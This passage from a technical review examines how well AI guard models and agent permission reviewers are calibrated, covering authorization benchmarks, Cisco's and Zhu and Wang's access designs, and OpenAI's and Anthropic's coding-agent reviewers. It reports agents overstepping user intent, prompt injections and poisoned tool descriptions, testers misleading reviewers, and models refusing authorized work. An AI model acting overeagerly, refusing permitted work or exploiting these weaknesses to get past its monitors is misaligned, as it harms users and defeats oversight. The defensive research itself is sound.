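| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 | 0.927 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.35 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 | 0.941 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.63 | 0.814 |

Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but its probabilities were among the less reliable. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three measures. A guard that always output 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69, so Llama Guard 4's log loss of 1.69 means it made some mistakes with extremely high confidence.

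These numbers do not show that calibration has improved since 2024, because differences in setup can evidently change the result by about a factor of two. Llama Guard 3 is in both studies, and its ECE on OpenAI's moderation data was 0.139 in the earlier one and 0.071 in the later one.

LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them when the text is labeled safe and when it is labeled unsafe, whereas the other models predict the word "unsafe". The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the log-likelihood under the "unsafe" label minus the log-likelihood under the "safe" label. This formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of the traffic is unsafe, a score of 0.92 corresponds to about a 10% probability that the text is unsafe.

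Some newer guards still score the wrong text. Lek and colleagues tested 250 pairs in which the same safe reply followed a safe question and an unsafe one. With the unsafe question, the share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The increase was 6 points for LLaDA-Guard and zero for ShieldGemma, which uses a separate prompt for replies. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' scores change when a text is paraphrased, and that training a guard to score paraphrases alike also improved its calibration.

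Some newer guards reason before they answer, but the reasoning may add little to the verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had one such guard write out its reasoning again, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed. Repeated samples would therefore agree on nearly all of its verdicts, probably including most of the wrong ones. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, was slightly better at detecting harmful replies (an F1 of 0.773 compared with 0.766) and about 150 times faster. The reasoning guard was better overall at detecting harmful requests.

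Some commercial guards return only a verdict. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is correct, which is a confidence value in the full sense. They used three open guards in place of commercial ones and tested each estimator on a dataset not used to train it. The guards themselves were right in only 58% to 69% of cases, averaged over 13 datasets, and missed roughly half of the harmful inputs.

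The best fine-tuned estimator had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the guard, but an ECE of 0.21 to 0.23. With the best ranking for each guard, a gate could have enforced 24% to 36% of the verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. These percentages depend on thresholds chosen from the test results, so a gate that had to choose its threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank decisions, not as probabilities.

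### Scores for intent

A classifier can also score the user's intent, as in Zhu and Wang's design, where the system issues a certificate for the kind of action the user requested. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on this kind of task. It measured calibration on 500 voice assistant requests, each of which the models had to match to one of 60 intents.

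Among the models the study highlights, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was right 62% of the time, to 0.768 for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which was right 6% of the time. The most accurate model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was right 72% of the time but had an ECE of 0.335. Post-training made calibration worse in five of eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and better in three.

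Ganesh and colleagues give two warnings about these figures. The first is that longer labels tend to get lower confidence values, because the value is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the label. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token label gets 0.9 and a three-token label gets 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate would reject the second label only because it is longer. An access system with labels such as "read" and "export customer records" would have this problem unless it corrected for length or used codes of equal length.

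An inaccurate model can also have a low expected calibration error (ECE). Pythia-1.4B had the lowest ECE, 0.032, but was right only 3% of the time. Its confidence was correspondingly low, which made it almost useless to a gate deciding which requests to allow.

For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error was labeling a request to play music as a question about music. The researchers suspect that the labels themselves overlap. In an access system, overlapping labels for reading and acting could lead to a certificate for the wrong operation.

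### The same action with and without permission

Even a perfectly calibrated guard model might measure the wrong thing. A refund is proper while the clerk has authority to give refunds and improper after a manager withdraws that authority, even though the refund itself is the same.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test around such cases in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each of its 50 scenarios has one fixed operation, down to the amount and the recipient, and four versions of the evidence about authorization. Two versions permit the operation and two forbid it, so a reviewer that always allows or always blocks is wrong half the time. Three security experts labeled the 200 cases independently and agreed unanimously on 186. The researchers tested eight guardrail setups on 160 of the cases and carried out every allowed operation in a local environment.

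| Setup | Forbidden operations carried out (of 80) | Permitted operations carried out (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

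Qwen3Guard judged the cases by a fixed list of harmful content, while all the other setups received the authorization policy. Qwen3Guard let through every permitted operation and 90% of the forbidden ones. Treated as a two-level score, its verdicts separate forbidden from permitted operations with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. The 4-billion-parameter version used here is good at recognizing harmful text. Its ranking score for harmful content was 0.940 in the tests by Lek and colleagues, among the best of the 13 guards. However, a routine refund contains no harmful text for it to detect.

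GPT-OSS Safeguard had the reverse result in the *CorrectGuard* tests, missing 49% of harmful inputs but getting every authorization case right. A guard can therefore judge permission if it receives the policy and the evidence, and its accuracy on harmful content does not predict its accuracy on permission.

The 50 scenarios may be too easy for the best models. Jing and colleagues also tested the models on 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control engines, OpenFGA and Cedar, using the engines' decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of the requests, Safeguard on 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4%. Safeguard mostly erred by wrongly denying requests (174 of the 767 permitted ones), while Qwen3.5-9B wrongly granted 261 of the 448 forbidden ones.

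Qwen3.5-27B wrongly granted one request, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. One error in 758 grants puts the error rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but only for independent requests drawn from the same source, and many of these requests share a policy. The examples are also public, so the model may have seen some in training. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the wrongful grant but also rejected 171 permitted requests.

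The study also shows what happens when malformed output blocks a request instead of letting it through. In one experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to write out its findings and evidence in a structured format. The gate blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because the software could not parse the model's answer. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 went ahead, and the gate still blocked every forbidden request. Counting blocked requests therefore overstates how well a gate judges permission, just as a failed check that reports zero overstates how safe the content is.

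Jing and colleagues found that some models can judge permission from the evidence. They scored decisions, not confidence values, so their results don't show whether those models would be less confident when wrong.

### Whether refusals depend on authorization

A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to permission. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models as agents that must decide for themselves whether to act. In each of its 135 pairs of scenarios, the two differ only in one fact about authorization, such as whether the user's session permits an action or whether a verified colleague wrote a document. The agent should act in one scenario and refuse in the other.

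The models first received no information about authorization, which is the default in four agent systems the researchers examined. They then received a list of the session's permissions and a label showing who wrote each document. For the last row of the table, the researchers also added a program that blocks every unauthorized call.

| Condition | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Both halves correct |
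|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization information | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Permissions and source labels | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus a program that blocks unauthorized calls | 100% | 63% | 63% |

On average, the information more than doubled the share of unauthorized requests that models refused but hardly changed how many authorized requests they completed. Individual models erred in opposite directions. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones, whereas GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed 33% to 61% of authorized ones.

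When the models had the relevant information and refused, a judge model classified about 90% of the refusals as citing it. This is fairly good evidence that the models were using the authorization facts and not just reacting to alarming content. But in an audit of 500 cases where the models failed to carry out authorized requests, 22% of the failures were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the data (e.g. "this is HR data") and did not mention authorization. In another 12%, the response cited a missing authorization, although the system had not reported one missing.

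Giving models more information changed the reasons for failures more than the number of failures. Refusals based on sensitivity fell from 27% of failures, when models had only the source labels, to 18% when they had both kinds of information. False claims of missing authorization rose from 4% to 15%. If a refusal mentions only sensitivity, an operator could refer it to a person instead of enforcing it, although nobody has tested this.

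In two of the benchmark's three groups of scenarios, ordinary code can find unauthorized calls by checking the permission list, so no score is needed. In the third group, whether a call is authorized depends on who wrote the document behind the request. To check this, code would have to track which text caused which call, and the agent systems the researchers examined do not do this.

### Danger as a cost

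Suppose 100 employees ask to export customer records, 50 of them have permission, and 10 of the exports would lead to a leak. A guard model that receives only the request and gives each request a danger score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated for harm. But the score is the same for employees with and without permission, so any threshold either allows all 100 exports or blocks them all. Recalibration can't fix this, because the score contains no information about who may export the records.

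The danger score could still help set Cg, the cost of a wrongful grant in the cost rule for thresholds. If asking a person costs 1, a mildly harmful action with Cg = 10 requires p, the probability that access is proper, to be at least 0.90, and a very harmful one with Cg = 1,000 requires at least 0.999. The value of p has to come from evidence about permission.

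## Two enterprise designs that route requests by confidence

Fleming and colleagues at Cisco published a design in October 2025 that sends a request to a person for a decision if either its risk score or the model's uncertainty about its own plan is too high. The intent certificates that Zhu and Wang proposed in June 2026 also contain a confidence value, but it can only remove permissions that the agent already has. The difference matters most when the model reports high confidence in a wrong plan, because only the risk score can then send the request to a person in the Cisco design, whereas high confidence in a certificate still can't add permissions.

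### Cisco's task-based design

Task-based access control grants permissions for one task and only while the task lasts. Normally an authorization service looks the task up in a database that lists the tools and operations it needs. Agents often come up with tasks that no database contains, so Fleming and colleagues replace the database with a language model. A request then goes through these steps:

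1. The agent submits its goal in plain words.
2. The service gives the model the goal, some security principles (such as a preference for read-only access) and a list of tools, each with a risk score set by the organization.
3. The model writes a policy, which is a list of permitted tools and operations.
4. The model combines the risk scores of those tools into a composite risk R, for example by taking the highest.
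5. The model estimates its uncertainty v, from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure).
6. The gate refers the request to a security officer if R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty, and otherwise approves it.

After approval, the system issues a signed token that lists the permitted operations, and an enforcement point in front of each tool checks the token. The gate never denies a request itself.

The paper works through two requests, with thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty.

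| | Security incident | Sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Isolate a compromised database, analyze its traffic and restore a replacement from backup | Read the day's new sales leads and post a count to Slack |
| Tool risks | Firewall change 9.5, database restore 7.0 | Reading leads 3.0, posting 2.0 |
| Composite risk | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Outcome | An analyst reviews and approves it, and the token lasts about 10 minutes | Automatic approval with a token of standard duration |

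These numbers are illustrative. The paper reports no experiment and leaves calibration to future work.

In both examples, the gate would have reached the same decision from the risk score alone. Uncertainty affects the decision only when the risk is 8.0 or less. A task that only restored the database would have a risk of 7.0, so the gate would approve it whenever the model reported an uncertainty of 0.6 or less. Fleming and colleagues want the model's confidence to match the true probability that its plan is correct. If it did, this lax limit would let the gate approve a plan with only a 40% chance of being correct. The costs used earlier for setting thresholds would give a limit of 0.01.

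The paper lists three ways to measure uncertainty: running the model repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off, comparing the policies of several models, or sampling one model repeatedly and measuring how much its plans differ in meaning. The workflow uses none of these and instead prompts the model to "reflect on the complexity and novelty of the request", which produces a stated confidence. Stated confidence can disagree with measured uncertainty. For example, ten samples could contain four different policies, with each sample reporting an uncertainty of 0.10.

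A familiar request can also be riskier than it looks. The sales agent's policy lets it read leads and post to Slack but doesn't limit the post to a count of leads, so the agent could post the full list without exceeding its token's permissions. Taking the highest of the tools' risk scores misses this too, because each tool is fairly harmless alone and the danger comes from combining them.

The model also calculates the composite risk. If it wrote 3.0 instead of 9.5 and reported low uncertainty, the gate would approve the firewall change. Ordinary code could recompute the score from the policy and the tool list, since it is the highest of a few numbers. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could word its goal to manipulate the model, and they leave defenses to future work.

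They suggest storing approved decisions and reusing them for identical requests to save time. A wrong approval given with high confidence would then recur without the model reassessing the request. The stored risk score could also be out of date if the organization has since raised the score of one of the tools.

Calibrating the uncertainty value would require policies that someone has labeled right or wrong, and a new task has none. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which trains probes on a judge model's internal activations, lists the lack of ground-truth verdicts as a limitation of its method. Cisco's design logs the goal, policy, risk and uncertainty of every request, so officers could label a random sample. An operator could then use those labels to set the threshold by risk control, as Badshah and colleagues did for judge models. However, the guarantee from risk control assumes that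 future requests resemble the labeled ones, and Cisco's design is meant for tasks that differ from them.

Other Cisco research has tested the underlying skill of matching tools to tasks. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025) found that models struggle more as a task needs more permissions. Outshift by Cisco's *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. All four did well on single requests but had more trouble recognizing irrelevant tool requests in long conversations where models played the user, the assistant and the tools. The study measured the accuracy of decisions, not of confidence values, so it does not show whether a model's uncertainty would rise when its accuracy falls.

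### A confidence value that can only remove permissions

Zhu and Wang start from an agent's standing permissions, which an existing gateway called OpenPort enforces. For each request, a classifier writes an intent certificate. It records the kind of action the user asked for, the records it may touch, limits on its effects, an expiry time and a confidence value. The gateway hides tools that don't fit the certificate and checks each call against it. In short,

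allowed = permitted by standing policy AND certificate valid AND call fits certificate.

Because all three conditions must hold, no certificate can allow a forbidden call, however confident the classifier is. At worst, a wrong certificate fails to narrow the agent's permissions. This is true for any classifier, provided the gateway works correctly.

A certificate can specify one of six outcomes:

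- Allow: the call runs at once.
- Draft: the gateway saves the proposed change for someone to approve.
- Preflight: the gateway first works out the impact of the change and ties any approval to that exact request.
- Confirm: someone must explicitly approve the action.
- Clarify: the system asks the user what they meant.
- Deny: the call does not run.

The gateway chooses among them by working down a list of conditions.

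| Condition, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| Standing policy forbids the tool | Deny |
| The request contains conflicting intents | Deny, or split the request |
| The request has several steps | Issue a separate certificate for each step |
| Confidence is low | Clarify |
| The action is high-risk, such as a deletion or export | Confirm and preflight |
| Confidence is medium | Draft or preflight |
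| Confidence is high and risk is low | Allow, within the certificate's limits |

The paper gives no numbers for the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence. A confidence value that is too low leads to an unnecessary question or draft, while one that is too high lets a low-risk call that needed review run immediately. A high-risk call gets the same treatment at medium and high confidence. For example, a request to delete transaction 123 needs confirmation even at 0.99, and the approval no longer applies if the agent switches to transaction 124 after the preflight.

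Certificates are optional so that existing software remains compatible. An agent that supplies no certificate still sees every tool its standing permissions cover, so an operator who wants certificates to narrow that set has to make them compulsory.

### What Zhu and Wang tested

The first test ran 176 hand-written tasks through the gateway without a language model. Of these, 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. Without certificates, the gateway accepted an unjustified tool, draft or action in all 74, although it executed none of them. With certificates written by simple rules, it accepted none. The rules identified the kind of action correctly in only 68% of the tasks, but their mistakes did not lead to unsafe access in this test.

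Language models wrote less reliable certificates. On 55 requests, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B identified the kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but identified the exact records only 18% to 58% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at both, but it marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution. Zhu and Wang conclude that the server's own risk rules must override the outcome a model suggests.

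In the end-to-end test, the same models wrote the certificates and proposed the tool calls. Each model attempted 34 synthetic tasks three times, for 306 trials in total. "Unsafe accepted authority" is the share of attack or ambiguous trials in which the gateway accepted something the user's request did not justify.

| Model | Unsafe accepted authority (of 66 trials) | Unsafe calls executed | Benign trials that produced a usable draft (of 36) | Benign trials completed without review |
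|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2424 (16) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0909 (6) | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.2727 (18) | 0 | 9 | 0 |

All 40 accepted cases ended as drafts that nobody executed. In 24 of them, the agent proposed a larger amount than the user had asked for. The other 16 came from poisoned tool descriptions, which are meant to mislead the model.

The absence of unsafe executions is limited evidence of safety, because none of the 108 benign trials finished without review either. Most of them (67) failed because the model produced a malformed call. As with the smartphone setting that granted almost nothing, a gate that executes no requests will have no unsafe executions. OpenPort had also prevented every unsafe execution in the first test without certificates, so the result is mainly due to its rule of turning risky changes into drafts.

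Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules. Requiring certificates to state their limits in a standard form, and enforcing those limits, would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the usable drafts from 36 to 15.

The paper never compares the certificates' confidence values with their correctness. One check runs 12 invented confidence states through the routing rules, and all 12 reached the expected outcome. This tests the rules but not the classifier. In one recorded trial, GPT-OSS-120B gave an ambiguous request a confidence of 0.2, and the system asked for clarification. Zhu and Wang list calibrated classifiers among the work still to do.

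Making the comparison would first require deciding what the confidence value refers to. GPT-OSS-120B identified the kind of action correctly in 85% of the 55 requests and the records in 58%. An average confidence of 0.85 would be about right for the action and 27 percentage points too high for the records. A certificate therefore needs a separate value for each part, or one value for the chance that every part is right.

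### One confident mistake in both designs

Suppose a user asks for a summary of this week's transactions, and the model misinterprets this as a request to export all transactions, with 95% confidence. That is an uncertainty of 0.05 in Cisco's design and a confidence of 0.95 in Zhu and Wang's. Suppose also that the export tool has a risk score of 6.0.

In Cisco's design, the model writes a policy that includes the export tool. Both values are below their thresholds, so the gate approves the request and the system issues a token. The token permits exports, so the enforcement point allows the call. The design would stop this mistake only if the organization had given the export tool a risk score above 8.0 and the model had reported that score correctly.

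Where Zhu and Wang's design stops it depends on the agent's standing permissions and on the kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Cisco's design | Zhu and Wang's design |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the request as an export, which the agent's standing permissions forbid | The export runs | The gateway denies it |
| Reads the request as an export, which the standing permissions allow | The export runs | A person must confirm it after a preflight |
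| Reads the request as "show all transactions" | The agent reads them all | The agent reads them all |

Neither design catches the last mistake. Reading is a low-risk action, so high confidence leads straight to "allow". The gateway checks the call against the certificate, but the certificate contains the same mistake. Only a limit in the standing policy, such as a maximum date range, would stop the agent. This kind of error could be common, since even the best model in the pilot got the records wrong in 42% of requests.

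Cisco's design could also use the ceiling. Before issuing a token, ordinary code could delete any permission in the model's policy that a standing policy forbids. Whoever writes the standing policy would only have to list what the agent must never do, without foreseeing each task.

Other systems use limits that can only tighten. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, in which a model may choose the permissions but cryptographic tokens prevent an agent from passing on more than it received. The tokens limit later delegation but do not correct a first grant that was too broad. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* also describes keeping a record of which sensitive resources the agents working on a task have accessed, which can only reduce what they may still do. Such a rule could stop an agent that has read customer leads from sending messages outside the company, however confident the model is.

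### What a reviewer should see

Both designs send difficult requests to a person, and the information that person needs depends on what they have to decide. Guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, distinguishes two cases. In the "evaluator pattern", the agent makes a recommendation and the reviewer judges whether it is correct. The agent's confidence helps here because a low value suggests a mistake. In the "gate pattern", the agent proposes a high-risk action and the reviewer decides whether to permit it. In that case the agent's confidence is less useful, because the agent would not have proposed an action it rated as wrong. The reviewer needs signals from independent systems, such as policy checks, manipulation warnings and evidence that the action is unusual for this agent.

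Cisco's two thresholds roughly match these two situations. When only the uncertainty is too high, the officer mainly has to judge the model's plan. When the risk is too high, the officer has to decide whether to allow a dangerous action. The security incident exceeds both thresholds. To judge the plan, the officer should see the uncertainty of 0.75 with an explanation, such as "the model's confidence that these steps will contain the attack is low". To decide on the firewall change, the officer needs monitoring data that confirms the attack and a list of the services that the change would cut off.

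Fleming and colleagues' proposed dashboard shows the goal, the plan, the reason for the referral and the model's uncertainty. Apart from the tools' risk scores, all of this comes from the agent or from the model that wrote the plan. If a request exceeded only the risk threshold, the screen might show a low uncertainty, such as 0.05, next to a dangerous action and make the officer less careful. AWS warns that reviewers over-trust high scores when nobody explains what they mean. Leaving the uncertainty off the screen may be better when only the risk threshold is exceeded.

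The explanation of a score also has to match what the score measures. For evaluator reviews, AWS recommends a grounding score, which measures whether the source material supports the agent's response. A recommendation can be well supported by its sources and still be wrong, for example if the source is an outdated policy.

In Zhu and Wang's design, the draft and the preflight give the reviewer more concrete information than a confidence value does. If a user asks for a reimbursement of $23.50 and the agent drafts one for $2,350, the classifier may be right to assign high confidence that the user wants to create a reimbursement, but that value doesn't measure whether the amount is correct. The screen should show the user's own words next to the amount in the draft. This would be relevant to the 24 unsafe drafts with inflated amounts, though neither paper tested whether reviewers catch such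 errors.

AWS also recommends showing similar past decisions and flagging any confidence value far from the average for that type of operation. These averages are valid only for the model that produced the values, so an operator who switched models would need to start a new history.

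## Coding-agent reviewers that give a verdict instead of a probability

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Two widely used ones, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can require the developer's approval before each risky step. Both can now send that decision to a second model instead, which allows or blocks the action without giving a confidence value. Anyone who wants to know how likely a verdict is to be correct has to estimate it from the reviewer's error rates and how common bad actions are.

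### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Other actions, such as most network requests, need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether to approve these actions. At launch, this agent ran on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning.

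According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale.

In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

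Trębacz and colleagues also measured how often the reviewer was right. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved themselves. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior, in which an agent goes further than the user would want in order to help. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections designed to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, mainly because the reviewer rated some of them too minor to block. The researchers often agreed with those ratings.

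A denial comes with instructions for Codex to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and not to attempt workarounds. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, the software interrupts the agent's turn. This limit matters because the reviewer could mistakenly approve any new attempt. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of passing, an agent that tried three harmful actions would get at least one approved 26% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since the reviewer would tend to judge similar attempts alike. OpenAI reports that its testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and does not present the feature as a guarantee of security.

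### How Codex's reviewer lost its risk score

Codex's reviewer originally returned a number. The first version, added in March 2026 in a code change titled *Add guardian approval MVP*, had to give a risk level (low, medium or high), a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence. The gate then applied one rule:

approve if risk score < 80.

A comment in the code equated scores below 80 with low and medium risk, but the rule did not use the risk level, so a request labeled "high" with a score of 79 would have passed.

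If the review failed, returned malformed output or took more than 90 seconds, the software recorded a score of 100 and denied the request. Recording 100 is safer than returning zero, as OpenAI's hallucination check does when it has no answer, but a log of scores alone still wouldn't distinguish failed reviews from dangerous actions. Codex now reports timeouts separately and sends the main agent a message that a timeout does not prove an action unsafe.

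The score disappeared within about a month. A second code change, *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*, still included it, in a format that the developers labeled unstable and expected to change soon. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) dates that change to March 13. The output format that *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) described on April 10 has no score. It adds a fourth risk level, "critical", and a rating of how far the user has authorized the action, from "unknown" to "high".

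By May, the reviewer combined the two ratings. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* that low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. OpenAI (2026) gives a shorter version of this rule in its account of how its staff use Codex.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its posts or documentation on Auto-review why it dropped the score. One possible reason is that a guard model's danger score cannot show whether an action is permitted. With separate ratings for danger and authorization, the amount of authorization an action needs can depend on how dangerous it is.

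The change also means operators can no longer make the gate stricter by lowering the cutoff from 80 to 70, or check logged scores against outcomes. To make the reviewer stricter, they have to rewrite its policy text.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules first allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. A classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, judges everything else in up to two stages.

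The first stage produces a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Most actions pass this stage. If the answer is "yes", the model reads the same material again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. The single token's probability could serve as a confidence value, but Anthropic describes using only the answer.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows.

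| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it allows about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common bad actions are. For each additional wrongful grant, the second stage avoids about 780 wrongful denials if 1 in 1,000 actions is bad, and about 77 if 1 in 100 is bad. The second stage is worthwhile in both cases if a wrongful grant is 20 times as bad as a wrongful denial, as assumed earlier.

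The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%, even if the 52 actions are typical of overeager behavior.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

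The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for its action and keeps out text an attacker may have planted. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the removed material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly requested.

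### From error rates to confidence in a verdict

Let b be the share of reviewed actions that are bad, r the share of bad actions that the reviewer denies (its recall), and f its false-alarm rate. The probability that a denial is right is

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

OpenAI's figures suggest that its reviewer denies 90.3% of bad actions (r = 0.903) and 0.9% of harmless ones (f = 0.009), assuming all the user-approved requests in its sample were harmless. If 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions is bad, only 9% of the reviewer's denials are correct, about the same share as for alarms from OpenAI's prompt injection check. The lower half of the table applies the same calculation to Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17%.

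| Error rates | Share of actions that are bad | Denials that are right | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99.99% |
| Auto-review | 1 in 100 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Auto mode | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 99.98% |
| Auto mode | 1 in 100 | 68% | 99.8% |

The rows do not show which product is better, because the companies used different test cases. The rows are also accurate only if a reviewer's error rates on real bad actions match those on test cases.

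Approvals look reliable mainly because bad actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, a gate that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. At OpenAI's error rates, the reviewer reduces bad approvals from 100 to about 10 per 100,000 actions.

A denial that is right only 9% of the time can still be reasonable, because both products let the agent try another approach afterward, so a wrongful denial often leads only to a retry. Denying has a lower expected cost than referring the request to a person if a wrongful denial costs less than about 1.1 times as much as a referral. At the costs used earlier, the gate should refer the request.

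Anthropic's miss rate comes from a small sample, and that uncertainty matters more for approvals than for denials. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad and the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, then 15% to 19% of denials would be right, and the reviewer would approve 9 to 30 bad actions per 100,000 actions.

The 0.9% false-alarm rate has a different weakness, which is that users sometimes approve requests they shouldn't. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that users approve commands without fully understanding them. If 1 in 100 requests were bad, and users approved every harmless request and 86% of the bad ones, most of the reviewer's apparent false alarms would be correct denials. Its true false-alarm rate would be about 0.12%, and 88% of its denials would be right instead of 50%.

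The snapshot doesn't show whether the denials were correct. Seven denials in 720 reviews is a rate of about 1%. A reviewer with a 0.9% false-alarm rate would produce that if 1 in 1,000 actions were bad, and nearly all its denials would be wrong. A reviewer with a 0.12% false-alarm rate would produce about the same rate if 1 in 100 actions were bad, but nearly all its denials would be right. The only way for an operator to find out which is closer to the truth is to have someone who understands the commands label a sample of denials, along with a sample of approvals to look for bad actions the reviewer missed.

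### How many dangerous commands people catch

The 86% figure comes from an experiment with human reviewers, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

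The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Both stopped it in 137 cases, and neither did in 110. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding their judgment to auto mode would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing too many. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article. Those rates are weaker evidence of fatigue, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. The same users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval,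 so they seem to pay attention to some requests.

The experiment probably understates how careful developers are with their own systems, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

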